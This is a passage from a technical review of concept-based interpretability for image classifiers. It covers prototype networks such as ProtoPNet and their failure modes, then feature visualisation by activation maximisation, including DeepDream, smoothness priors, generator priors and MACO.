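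The method can also show where a concept appears in a new image. It finds the concept scores that best rebuild the image's activations, then calculates how each score would change if each pixel changed, giving a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Fel and colleagues interpret the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of shovels. The heatmaps for these concepts highlighted the ground and the astronaut's legs.

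To test whether this helps people, Fel and colleagues used a benchmark in which participants study images with a network's predictions and some form of explanation. The participants then predict the network's output for new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so values above 1 mean the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Red foxes and kit foxes |
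|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the network. In the last of three sessions, participants with CRAFT predicted 95.5% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% without explanations. With the leaves, CRAFT was barely better than a heatmap, and with the foxes, where the task was to understand complicated errors, no method helped. The results show that crops can be useful, but the benchmark had no group that saw whole images with high concept scores, so it didn't test whether crops are more useful than the photographs they came from.

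Fel and colleagues also ran an intruder test, in which people saw five crops from the same class and had to pick the one that showed a different concept. Experts in machine learning were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% by chance. With the more specific concepts from an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although only the second rise was statistically significant. The tests differed too much to compare these scores directly with the 99% for ACE.

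People still have to interpret the crops. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that a cluster of crops can still lead people to see what they expect. The factorisation may also have more than one solution, although their results varied little between runs.

### Patches inside the classifier

ACE and CRAFT analyse a trained network, so they have to estimate which concepts it uses. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that makes its predictions by comparing parts of an image with stored patches. To identify birds, it stores ten patches, each as a vector, for each of 200 species.

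A convolutional network first turns the image into a seven-by-seven grid with a list of activations at each position. ProtoPNet compares every stored vector with all 49 lists, finds the closest, and converts the distance *d* into a similarity score:

*s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))*

Here *ε* is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If *ε* is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 when *d²* is 0.1, and 0.7 when *d²* is 1. For each species, the final layer takes a weighted sum of the scores. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a stored patch showing the head of that species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored patch showing a wing.

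Training adjusts the network and the stored vectors together to improve the classifier's predictions, bring at least one position in each image close to a stored vector of the right species, and keep all positions far from the vectors of other species. The last two aims resemble Rosch's account of prototypes.

At this stage, a stored vector is a list of numbers and has no picture attached. In a step called projection, ProtoPNet replaces it with the nearest list of activations from any training image of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, projection cannot change a correct prediction if the vectors move only a little and the network is confident enough. After projection, each vector corresponds exactly to one position in one training image. To display the vector, ProtoPNet enlarges that image's similarity map, keeps the top 5% of pixels and draws a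 rectangle around them.

ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs of birds was close to that of ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers, ranging from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above. Its design also avoids a weakness of patches found after training, since the stored vectors determine the prediction.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such classifiers, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is simple, the prediction depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third is an assumption about the pictures. It fails if the rectangle shows the wrong part of the image, or if people and the network find patches similar for different reasons.

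### Patches in the wrong place

The network compares lists of activations, which ProtoPNet relates to the rectangles of pixels shown to the viewer by enlarging the similarity map. This treats each position in the map as if it depended only on its own square of the image. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that a position may depend on the entire image. ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them.

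They tested the locations in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, a successor that uses the similarity scores to choose a path through a decision tree. For each stored patch, they blacked out up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels that a method marked as most important, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If the method had found the right pixels, the similarity should have dropped sharply.

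They compared the enlarged maps with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among lower layers, much as Concept Relevance Propagation does. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds maps of random numbers for comparison.

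For ProtoTree's stored bird patches, an average of 98% of the similarity remained when the pixels were chosen with the enlarged map, 91% with SmoothGrad, 78% with PRP and 99% with random maps. The enlarged map, which is ProtoTree's own method, was therefore hardly better than guessing. For a ProtoPNet trained on cropped birds, 39% remained with the enlarged map, 31% with PRP and 77% with random maps. The bird is probably harder to miss in a cropped photograph because it fills much of the image.

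Misplaced patches can make a network look biased. When Xu-Darme and colleagues cut patches from the enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's stored patches and 51.9% of the matching patches in new images showed almost nothing but background. A viewer could easily conclude that the network was recognising birds by branches and leaves. When they used PRP to cut the patches instead, with the same network, both figures fell to 0.5%.

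Gautam and colleagues, cited by Xu-Darme and colleagues, found the opposite error in ProtoPNet, whose imprecise patches could hide a network's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark. Several later classifiers, including ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, use the same code and could have the same problem.

### Similar for the network, different for people

Even a correctly placed patch shows many properties at once. A patch of a bird's head contains a shape, colours, a texture and perhaps traces of the camera or file format. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores agree with the similarities people see.

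The researchers started with an image of a bird whose head matched a stored patch of a head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, to raise the similarity to the patch elsewhere in the image and lower it at the head. People could not see the difference, but the network matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. In a test on 200 correctly classified images, the researchers moved at least one of the five best matches in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93.0% for another.

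Carefully designed noise of this kind misleads many neural networks, but it seldom occurs by accident. An experiment with such noise shows that a network can treat two patches as similar when a person would not, but not how often this happens in ordinary photographs. The second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more worrying because it needs no such noise. They saved the images of 100 of the 200 bird species with strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Compression could differ in this way by accident if a data set came from several sources.

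After training on these images, ProtoPNet matched patches in ways that looked sensible. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from the test images, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The network had partly learned to recognise species by compression, but its explanations showed matching parts of birds and gave no sign that compression had contributed to the match.

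In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested what people learn from such explanations. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%.

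In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the correct species, so chance was 25%. For images the network had classified correctly, they chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They did better with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, at 71.2%, but this fell to 26.4% for images the network had misclassified.

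Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Misplaced patches may explain part of this, since people may have rated regions that the network was not comparing. Difficulty with decision trees probably does not explain ProtoTree's poor results, because participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree.

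The participants were not bird experts, and Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. The researchers left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details. They asked participants to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree because pilot participants had found the full decision process overwhelming.

### Proposed repairs

The easiest repair is to change how the patch is cut. PRP does this on a trained network without changing its predictions. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPool instead changes the similarity score, so that stored patches stay local and are less likely to represent background. They had not yet measured how well this works.

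Locating patches more accurately does not help when the network and people disagree about which patches are similar. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tried training ProtoPNet on images with designed noise. This reduced the success rate of their attack from 99.5% to 34.0% for one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

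Compression was easier to deal with. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training images from all species, accuracy was nearly the same (about 75% with compression and 77% without), and the similarity scores became more stable. But this fix works only if someone already suspects compression is the problem.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each stored patch without changing the classifier. The method changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and records how the similarity score changes. If the score for a bird's wing falls when the hue changes but not when the texture does, the match depends on colour. Because each change applies to the whole image, the method does not need to know where the patch is. However, it can only test properties chosen in advance, and these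 five do not include JPEG compression.

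## How is an image optimised to show a concept?

Photographs and patches can only show what is in the data set. If every striped thing in it also has fur, no example will show stripes without fur. Activation maximisation avoids this limit by making a new image. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, whereas training adjusts the weights.

### The basic procedure

The researcher starts from an image, usually random noise, and repeatedly shifts its pixels along the gradient of the concept score. Each round replaces the image *x* with *x + η∇s(x)*, where *∇s(x)* is the gradient and *η* is a small number called the step size. The researcher stops after a set number of rounds, or when the score has almost stopped rising.

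Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses *a* and *b*, where zero is mid-grey and negative values are darker. If a unit's score is 3*a* − *b*, the gradient is (3, −1) for every image. With a step size of 0.5, each round adds 1.5 to *a*, subtracts 0.5 from *b* and raises the score by 5. The score can rise without limit, because making *a* brighter and *b* darker always increases it.

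Subtracting a penalty for extreme pixels gives the procedure somewhere to stop. With the penalty (*a*² + *b*²)/2, the quantity to maximise is

*3a − b − (a² + b²)/2*

and its gradient is (3 − *a*, −1 − *b*), which shrinks as the image approaches (3, −1):

| Round | Image (*a*, *b*) | Gradient | Score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 5 | 3.75 |
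| 2 | (2.25, −0.75) | (0.75, −0.25) | 7.5 | 4.69 |
| Limit | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | 10 | 5 |

The final image, one bright pixel and one slightly dark one, is a picture of the unit's weights. It has the best balance between score and penalty, although (30, −10) would score higher, at 100. A different penalty would therefore give a different picture.

In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image even without a penalty, because changing one pixel affects how the network responds to the others. The score can also have several peaks, and the starting image can determine which one the procedure climbs towards.

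### From handwritten digits to photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and named it "activation maximization". They were dissatisfied with top examples because a researcher has to decide how many to keep, work out what they have in common and guess which part of each one matters.

They used small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. After every step, they rescaled the image so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixels) matched the data set's average, instead of subtracting a penalty. In the two-pixel example, fixing the length at √10 would also give (3, −1).

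To test whether the starting noise mattered, they ran the procedure from nine random images for each unit. Most runs produced roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed the finished patterns back into the network, and each one mostly activated its own unit and not the others. Both results made it reasonable to treat one picture as a summary of a unit, at least in networks this small.

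Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They maximised the output for a class, *S(x)*, minus a penalty on the size of the pixels:

*S(x) − λ‖x‖²*

The two-pixel penalty is the case where *λ* is one half. The optimisation started from an image of zeros, and the average training image was added at the end, because the network had been trained on photographs with that average subtracted. The pictures were recognisable, and a single picture could show several aspects of a class's appearance.

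*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers because earlier optimised images had been less recognisable. It found that combining these regularisers gave clearer pictures.

### DeepDream

DeepDream made optimised images famous, but its purpose differs from that of most work on concept prototypes. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) began with the familiar method of altering random noise until the network classified it as a chosen class, such as "banana". This worked poorly until they also required the image to share statistical properties with natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. One set of images made this way showed dumbbells with arms attached.

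They then stopped choosing the concept. They gave the network a photograph, picked a layer, and amplified whatever the layer already responded to. This is DeepDream proper, and its score is the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations:

*s(x) = f₁(x)² + f₂(x)² + …*

The gradient of each term is 2fᵢ(x)∇fᵢ(x), so each unit affects the image in proportion to its current activation. A unit with an activation of 4 affects the image four times as much as a unit with an activation of 1, if their gradients ∇fᵢ(x) are equally large. This creates a feedback loop. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the next step makes the cloud more like a bird, which activates those units more strongly, until a detailed bird appears.

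The results depend on the layer, the photograph and the images used to train the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tended to add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added complex features or whole objects. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and leaves turned into birds and insects. One network produced mostly animals because it had been trained mostly on pictures of animals.

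A DeepDream image therefore roughly shows what kinds of thing a layer responds to, but not what any one unit responds to. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) draws the same contrast between showing what individual neurons do and showing what is "interesting to the network". The name can be confusing because some later papers use "DeepDream" for any activation maximisation, including optimising an image from random noise to activate a single concept vector.

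### Choosing what to maximise

The same algorithm produces different kinds of picture depending on the score. These are the main options for showing a single concept:

| Objective | What the researcher maximises | What tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A channel's activation at one position | One copy of a pattern, inside the receptive field |
| Channel | The channel's activations at all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
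| Class | The network's output for the class | Several parts or views of an object |
| Direction | *v · f(x)* | A blend of patterns from the units with large weights in *v* |

The score for a neuron covers a single position, so its gradient is zero for every pixel outside the neuron's receptive field, whereas the score for a channel includes every position, so optimising it can change every part of the image. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its pictures.

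For a class, the researcher must also choose whether to maximise the raw output or the probability. Classifiers usually turn raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. If there are only two classes, with outputs of 2 for "goose" and 1 for "ostrich", the probability of "goose" is 73%. Lowering the "ostrich" output to −3 raises this to 99%, although the "goose" output has not changed. Optimising an image for probability may therefore do more to remove ostrich features than to add goose features.

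Simonyan and colleagues tried optimising both raw outputs and probabilities, and got worse pictures with probabilities. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures with raw outputs, but suggests another possible reason, that the softmax function simply makes optimisation harder.

Researchers can use directions to combine units. *Feature Visualization* adds a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the optimised image is a black-and-white mosaic. Gradually shifting the weight from one unit to another produces a series of intermediate images.

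### Keeping noise out of the picture

*Feature Visualization* shows that simply following the gradient in a large image network fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Penalising large pixel values does little to prevent this, because very small changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to a high score.

The causes of these patterns are not fully understood, but one seems to be that many layers skip positions. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, but pixel 4 contributes to only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions.

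**Smoothness penalties** target such patterns directly. One version, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, it is 3 for a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 but only 1 for a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress genuine edges, since even the single edge in the second row is penalised. A bilateral filter partly avoids this by blurring the image while preserving strong edges.

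**Random shifts and rotations** suppress fine noise because it depends on exact alignment with the network's filters. Suppose a unit multiplies four neighbouring pixels by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results. The pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 scores 4, but shifting it by one pixel gives −1, 1, −1, 1, which scores −4. If the researcher randomly shifts the image before each step, the gains and losses cancel out and the pattern does not build up. A broad stripe can still build up because it barely changes when it moves by one pixel.

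These changes are small in *Feature Visualization*. Before each of the 2,560 steps, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by at most 5%, rotates it by at most 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

**Fourier parameters** describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large areas of light and dark to fine ones that make up small details. The program changes the strength of each wave instead of changing each pixel separately. In natural images, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so the program rescales the parameters to give them all a similar range.

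This rescaling affects how fast each wave grows. Suppose the strength of a broad wave is 10*u*, the strength of a fine wave is *w*, and the score is equally sensitive to both waves. The gradient for *u* is then ten times the gradient for *w*, and any change in *u* changes the broad wave's strength by ten times as much. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the broad wave a hundred times as much as the fine one. The program treats colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training images.

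Fourier parameters can represent any image and do not change its score, so fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. *Feature Visualization* finds that the pictures develop faster and look better with these parameters, especially when combined with random shifts and rotations. It does not establish whether the parameters only speed up the search or also lead it to different local maxima, because the optimisation was still making progress when it stopped.

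Some researchers go further and use a learned prior, a second model that keeps the optimised image close to realistic ones. This can make it unclear which model a detail came from.

### Several images at once

Even a clean picture may show only one of the things a unit responds to. The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimise several images together and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them:

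*total = s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … − λ × (similarity between the images)*

Similarity here does not mean similarity between pixels. For each image, the program calculates a table *G*, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

*Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)*

An entry in an image's table is large when two channels are active in the same places. The similarity of two images is the cosine between their tables. The table does not record where the channels are active, so moving a texture to another corner does not make two images count as different.

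The diversity term can correct a misleading first impression. A single optimised image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a of Inception V1 seems to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mainly to fur. The top examples support this broader description, since they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. For a unit in a later layer, the diversity term produces several kinds of ball.

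Optimising the images to differ from one another can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or separate the images in unnatural ways. The images of balls, for example, mix the football, golf ball and tennis ball instead of showing each one clearly. An alternative is to start the optimisation from different photographs in the data set, so that each run reaches a different local maximum. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues tried this, with limited success according to *Feature Visualization*.

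### Optimising a concept vector

To picture a concept vector *v*, a researcher changes an image *x* to maximise *v · f(x)*, keeping the vector and the layer *f* fixed. Kim and colleagues started from random images and did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies at every layer of Inception V1. They compared the pictures with their own idea of each concept and concluded that the vectors reflected the intended concepts.

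This comparison can expose a vector that is badly wrong, but a recognisable picture, like the sorted photographs, is only modest evidence that the vector is right. Someone who knows the vector is supposed to mean "knitted" may easily see knitting in a repetitive texture.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows similar pictures for successive layers of a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. For the concept "car", the pictures from earlier layers contain many square, box-like objects but no recognisable cars, while those from later layers contain whole sections of cars. Each layer's vector came from the same kind of training examples, so the difference lies in the information each layer makes available to the linear classifier.

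### Different layers, different concepts

It would be convenient if the "car" vectors in different layers were simply different descriptions of the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues give a precise test for this. Let *g* be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer, *a*, into those of a later layer. Two concept vectors *v₁* and *v₂* are consistent if, for every input,

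*g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂*

Adding the concept in the earlier layer must therefore have the same effect as adding it in the later one. This condition almost always fails, because most networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. If *a* is 2, adding 1 raises the result from 2 to 3. If *a* is −3, adding 1 gives −2, and the result stays at zero. The same *v₂* would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

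Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency is possible only if *g* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats whenever the input moves by *v₁*. They consider this unlikely in a real network. For "striped", they measured a smaller mismatch than for random vectors, so the stripes vectors in different layers do have something in common. However, the mismatch did not disappear even when they adjusted *v₂* to reduce it.

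The mismatch can change conclusions about a class. In one late layer, the stripes vector had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers the network seemed insensitive to it. Nicolson and colleagues scored 96 combinations of concept and class from 0, where the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, where every layer had the same sign. The average was 0.868, so most layers agreed. But about 14% of combinations scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the rest.

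A caption such as "the network's concept of a car" is too broad for a prototype, because the picture shows a direction in only one layer. The boxes in an early layer's picture may show that layer's vector as accurately as the car parts in a later layer's picture show the later vector. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making concept vectors in several layers.

### Entangled concepts

A vector can also respond to more than its name suggests. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a data set of simple coloured shapes in which they could control which properties occurred together. They trained networks on three versions:

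- every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common;
- only triangles could be red, but triangles could also have other colours;
- all triangles were red, and nothing else was.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the version with no link between colour and shape, and a small positive similarity when only triangles could be red. When red and triangles always went together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

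Even partial overlap between the vectors was misleading. In the version where triangles could have other colours, it made "red" seem important for the class "striped triangles". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red.

An optimised image would probably show this overlap too. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" point in nearly the same direction, optimising for either one is likely to produce red triangles, and a viewer cannot tell which property the researcher meant. The vectors for red, blue and green pointed partly away from each other, so "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". An image optimised for "red" may therefore lack blue and green, and a viewer would not guess why.

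The examples used to train a vector can also cause entanglement. Among the ImageNet concepts, the vector for "sidewalk" was similar to the one for "hedge", and many of the example photographs for "hedge" showed hedges beside a path or road. Paving in an optimised image of a hedge could therefore come from the choice of examples.

The choice of counterexamples also affects a concept's vector. For a network that diagnoses skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels, using images without either kind as counterexamples. The two vectors were more similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts, despite their opposite meanings. An image optimised for either vector might therefore show the presence of blood vessels more than their regularity. With random images as counterexamples, this pattern disappeared, but the classifiers used to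 obtain those vectors were only 50–65% accurate.

### Concepts tied to a position

A concept vector in a convolutional layer can have separate weights for each position, as in the example of stripes in opposite corners. To see where these weights are large, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the vector for each position and display the lengths as a map.

When the edges or the middle of the example photographs were greyed out, the map for "striped" was strongest in the area that remained visible. With ordinary photographs, the average map over 30 vectors was nearly uniform, but each vector's own map was uneven in a way that depended on which random photographs had served as counterexamples.

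An image optimised for a single vector may therefore have stripes on the left and almost none on the right by chance. Someone who sees only that image could conclude that the network associates stripes with the left side. Checking the map, or comparing images for several vectors, would guard against this mistake. But the network may really use position, and Nicolson and colleagues show that vectors for "striped on the left" and "striped on the right" can reveal when it does.

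### Changing a given input

Optimised images that start from noise show a concept without any context. Concept backpropagation, which Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, introduced, asks how a particular input would have to change for the network to represent the concept more strongly. It starts with a probe, which is a classifier trained on a layer's activations, much like the one behind a concept vector. For an input *x*, it then looks for a change *d* that minimises

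*λ₁ × |P(x + d) − o| + λ₂ × ‖d‖*

where *P* is the probe's output and *o* is the output that the researcher wants. The first part measures how far the result is from the target, and the second measures the size of the change.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the given image is (1, 1), which scores 2, and the target is 7. With both weights equal to 1, the best change is (1.5, −0.5), which gives (2.5, 0.5). This image reaches the target and is closer to the original than (3, −1) is. If *λ₂* were more than about 3.2 times *λ₁*, it would be best to leave the image unchanged.

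Changing pixels directly did not work for real images, because the method could satisfy the probe by adding large amounts of faint noise. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. They changed these numbers and looked at the reconstructed image, so the autoencoder served as an image prior.

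One experiment tested the concept of "loopiness" on handwritten digits, where 0, 6, 8 and 9 count as having loops, and another tested lightness on small pictures of clothes. The probe's output rose as intended in every example shown, but many of the digits ended up looking very different from the originals. For one piece of clothing, changing *λ₂* from 0.1 to 0.75 and then to 5 produced three very different pictures. The look of an optimised picture therefore depends heavily on *λ₂*, a setting that has nothing to do with the network's concept.

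The method also works on inputs other than images, where side effects are easier to measure. Hammersborg and Strümke used a small network trained on California housing data and increased the concept "bedrooms per person". In three of five examples, the method also noticeably increased the total number of rooms, which is not part of the concept's definition. They interpret this as entanglement inside the network. The result is plausible, since homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms.

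Side effects can also have other causes. In a version of chess on a six-by-six board, the method added and removed pieces to increase the threat to a queen. It usually succeeded, but it often changed pieces that seemed unrelated to the threat. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that these extra changes came from the difficulty of finding legal positions, rather than from how the network represents a threatened queen.

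## How much of an optimised image comes from the network?

The settings that make an optimised image readable can also change what it shows. When Hammersborg and Strümke varied a single weight, they got three very different pictures of the same piece of clothing. To learn about a network from such a picture, a viewer has to know which details come from the concept score and which come from the regulariser.

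### A smoothness penalty can change the content

In the two-pixel example, the unit's score is 3*a* − *b*, and with the penalty (*a*² + *b*²)/2 the best image is (3, −1), one bright pixel and one slightly dark one. Suppose the researcher also wants a smooth picture and adds the penalty 0.75(*a* − *b*)². The quantity to maximise becomes

*3a − b − (a² + b²)/2 − 0.75(a − b)²*

At the peak, both parts of the gradient are zero:

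*3 − a − 1.5(a − b) = 0*

*−1 − b + 1.5(a − b) = 0*

Adding the two equations gives *a* + *b* = 2, and subtracting them gives *a* − *b* = 1, so the best image is now (1.5, 0.5). The second pixel has changed from darker than mid-grey to brighter than mid-grey, although the unit responds more strongly when that pixel is dark. The score has fallen from 10 to 4. Other weights for the smoothness penalty give other pictures:

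| Weight | Best image (*a*, *b*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| 0.25 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 0.5) | 4 |
| Very large | close to (1, 1) | close to 2 |

Someone who saw only (1.5, 0.5) would conclude that the unit responds to brightness in both pixels. The picture has no visible flaw, and it looks more natural than the correct one.

### Regularisers as priors

Any regulariser of this kind amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the connection explicit. Activation maximisation looks for the peak of *s(x) − λR(x)*, where *R* stands for the penalties. The exponential function rises whenever its input rises, so the peak is in the same place for

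*exp(s(x) − λR(x)) = exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x))*

The factor exp(−*λR(x)*) acts as an image prior. It weights every image independently of the network, giving smaller weights to images with larger penalties. The factor exp(*s(x)*) gives larger weights to images with higher scores. The optimised image maximises the product of the two factors.

In the example, the original penalty corresponds to a bell curve in which the two pixels vary independently. With the smoothness penalty, they have a correlation of 0.6. This is a reasonable assumption about photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, but it has nothing to do with the unit. Leaving out the penalties would still leave a prior that treats all images as equally likely, and most possible images are noise.

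Since some prior is unavoidable, several groups have tried to get a better one from real photographs. The resulting images are more realistic, but this makes it harder to notice when a detail comes from the prior.

### Image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, produced the image with a second network, called a generator, which turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. They trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Another network was trained alongside it to distinguish its pictures from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realistic pictures.

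To picture a unit, they kept the generator *G* and the classifier fixed and changed only the code *y*, to maximise

*s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖*

The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code, so the search can reach only images the generator can produce.

The results looked much more like photographs than earlier optimised images did, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the realism came from the classifier or the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of every class. To make the altered copies, they cut each photograph into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.

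The same generator produced coherent objects in natural colours for the ordinary classes, but cut-up, wrongly coloured or washed-out objects for the altered ones. The layout, colour and sharpness of the pictures therefore depended on what the classifier had learned.

This is a strong test because the researchers knew what the correct pictures should look like. But the generator only had to rearrange, recolour or blur familiar things. The test doesn't show that the generator could draw a pattern unlike anything in ImageNet, or that it never adds details of its own.

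Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image optimised for "lawn mower" is better evidence that the unit responds to grass than a photograph of a lawn mower on grass would be. This argument is weaker when a generator produces the image, because if most lawn mowers in its training photographs stood on grass, the generator may draw the two together even when the unit responds only to the machine.

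The generator also makes networks hard to compare. Its images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet. This could be because the generator had learned from CaffeNet's activations, or because gradients are less useful in deeper networks. The generator was poor at drawing faces, so a distorted face would be weak evidence that the network's concept of a face is distorted.

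The researchers tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit, so choosing by appearance did not favour images with higher activation.

### Fixed magnitudes

A generator contains millions of learned weights, any of which might affect the picture. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, a method designed to use a prior simple enough to state exactly. MACO describes an image as a sum of waves, like the Fourier parameters in *Feature Visualization*. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases.

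They fixed the magnitudes for two reasons. First, experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Second, their pictures for a vision transformer, when made with ordinary Fourier parameters, had far stronger fine waves than photographs do. Fixing the magnitudes prevents this build-up of fine detail.

It also means that all MACO pictures have the same mixture of broad and fine waves. MACO cannot draw perfectly even stripes, which consist of only a few waves, because it has to include every other wave at its usual strength. If a unit responds to unusually fine texture all over the image, MACO cannot add more fine texture than an average photograph contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including any irrelevant cues it relies on, may require images with unnatural magnitudes.

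MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little noise before each step. These changes lower the score, as the smoothness penalty did in the two-pixel example. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average class output was about 5 with cropping and noise, 8.2 without cropping, and 11.7 without either. The images with the highest outputs were the least like real photographs of the class.

In a study with 174 participants, MACO's pictures helped people judge which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, gave the higher output for a class. Participants who had seen MACO pictures chose correctly more often than those who had seen pictures made with ordinary Fourier parameters. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no pictures. No group saw real photographs as examples.

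### Matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) relies more heavily on photographs. It optimises an image to produce activations like those of real reference images, rather than to maximise the score. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

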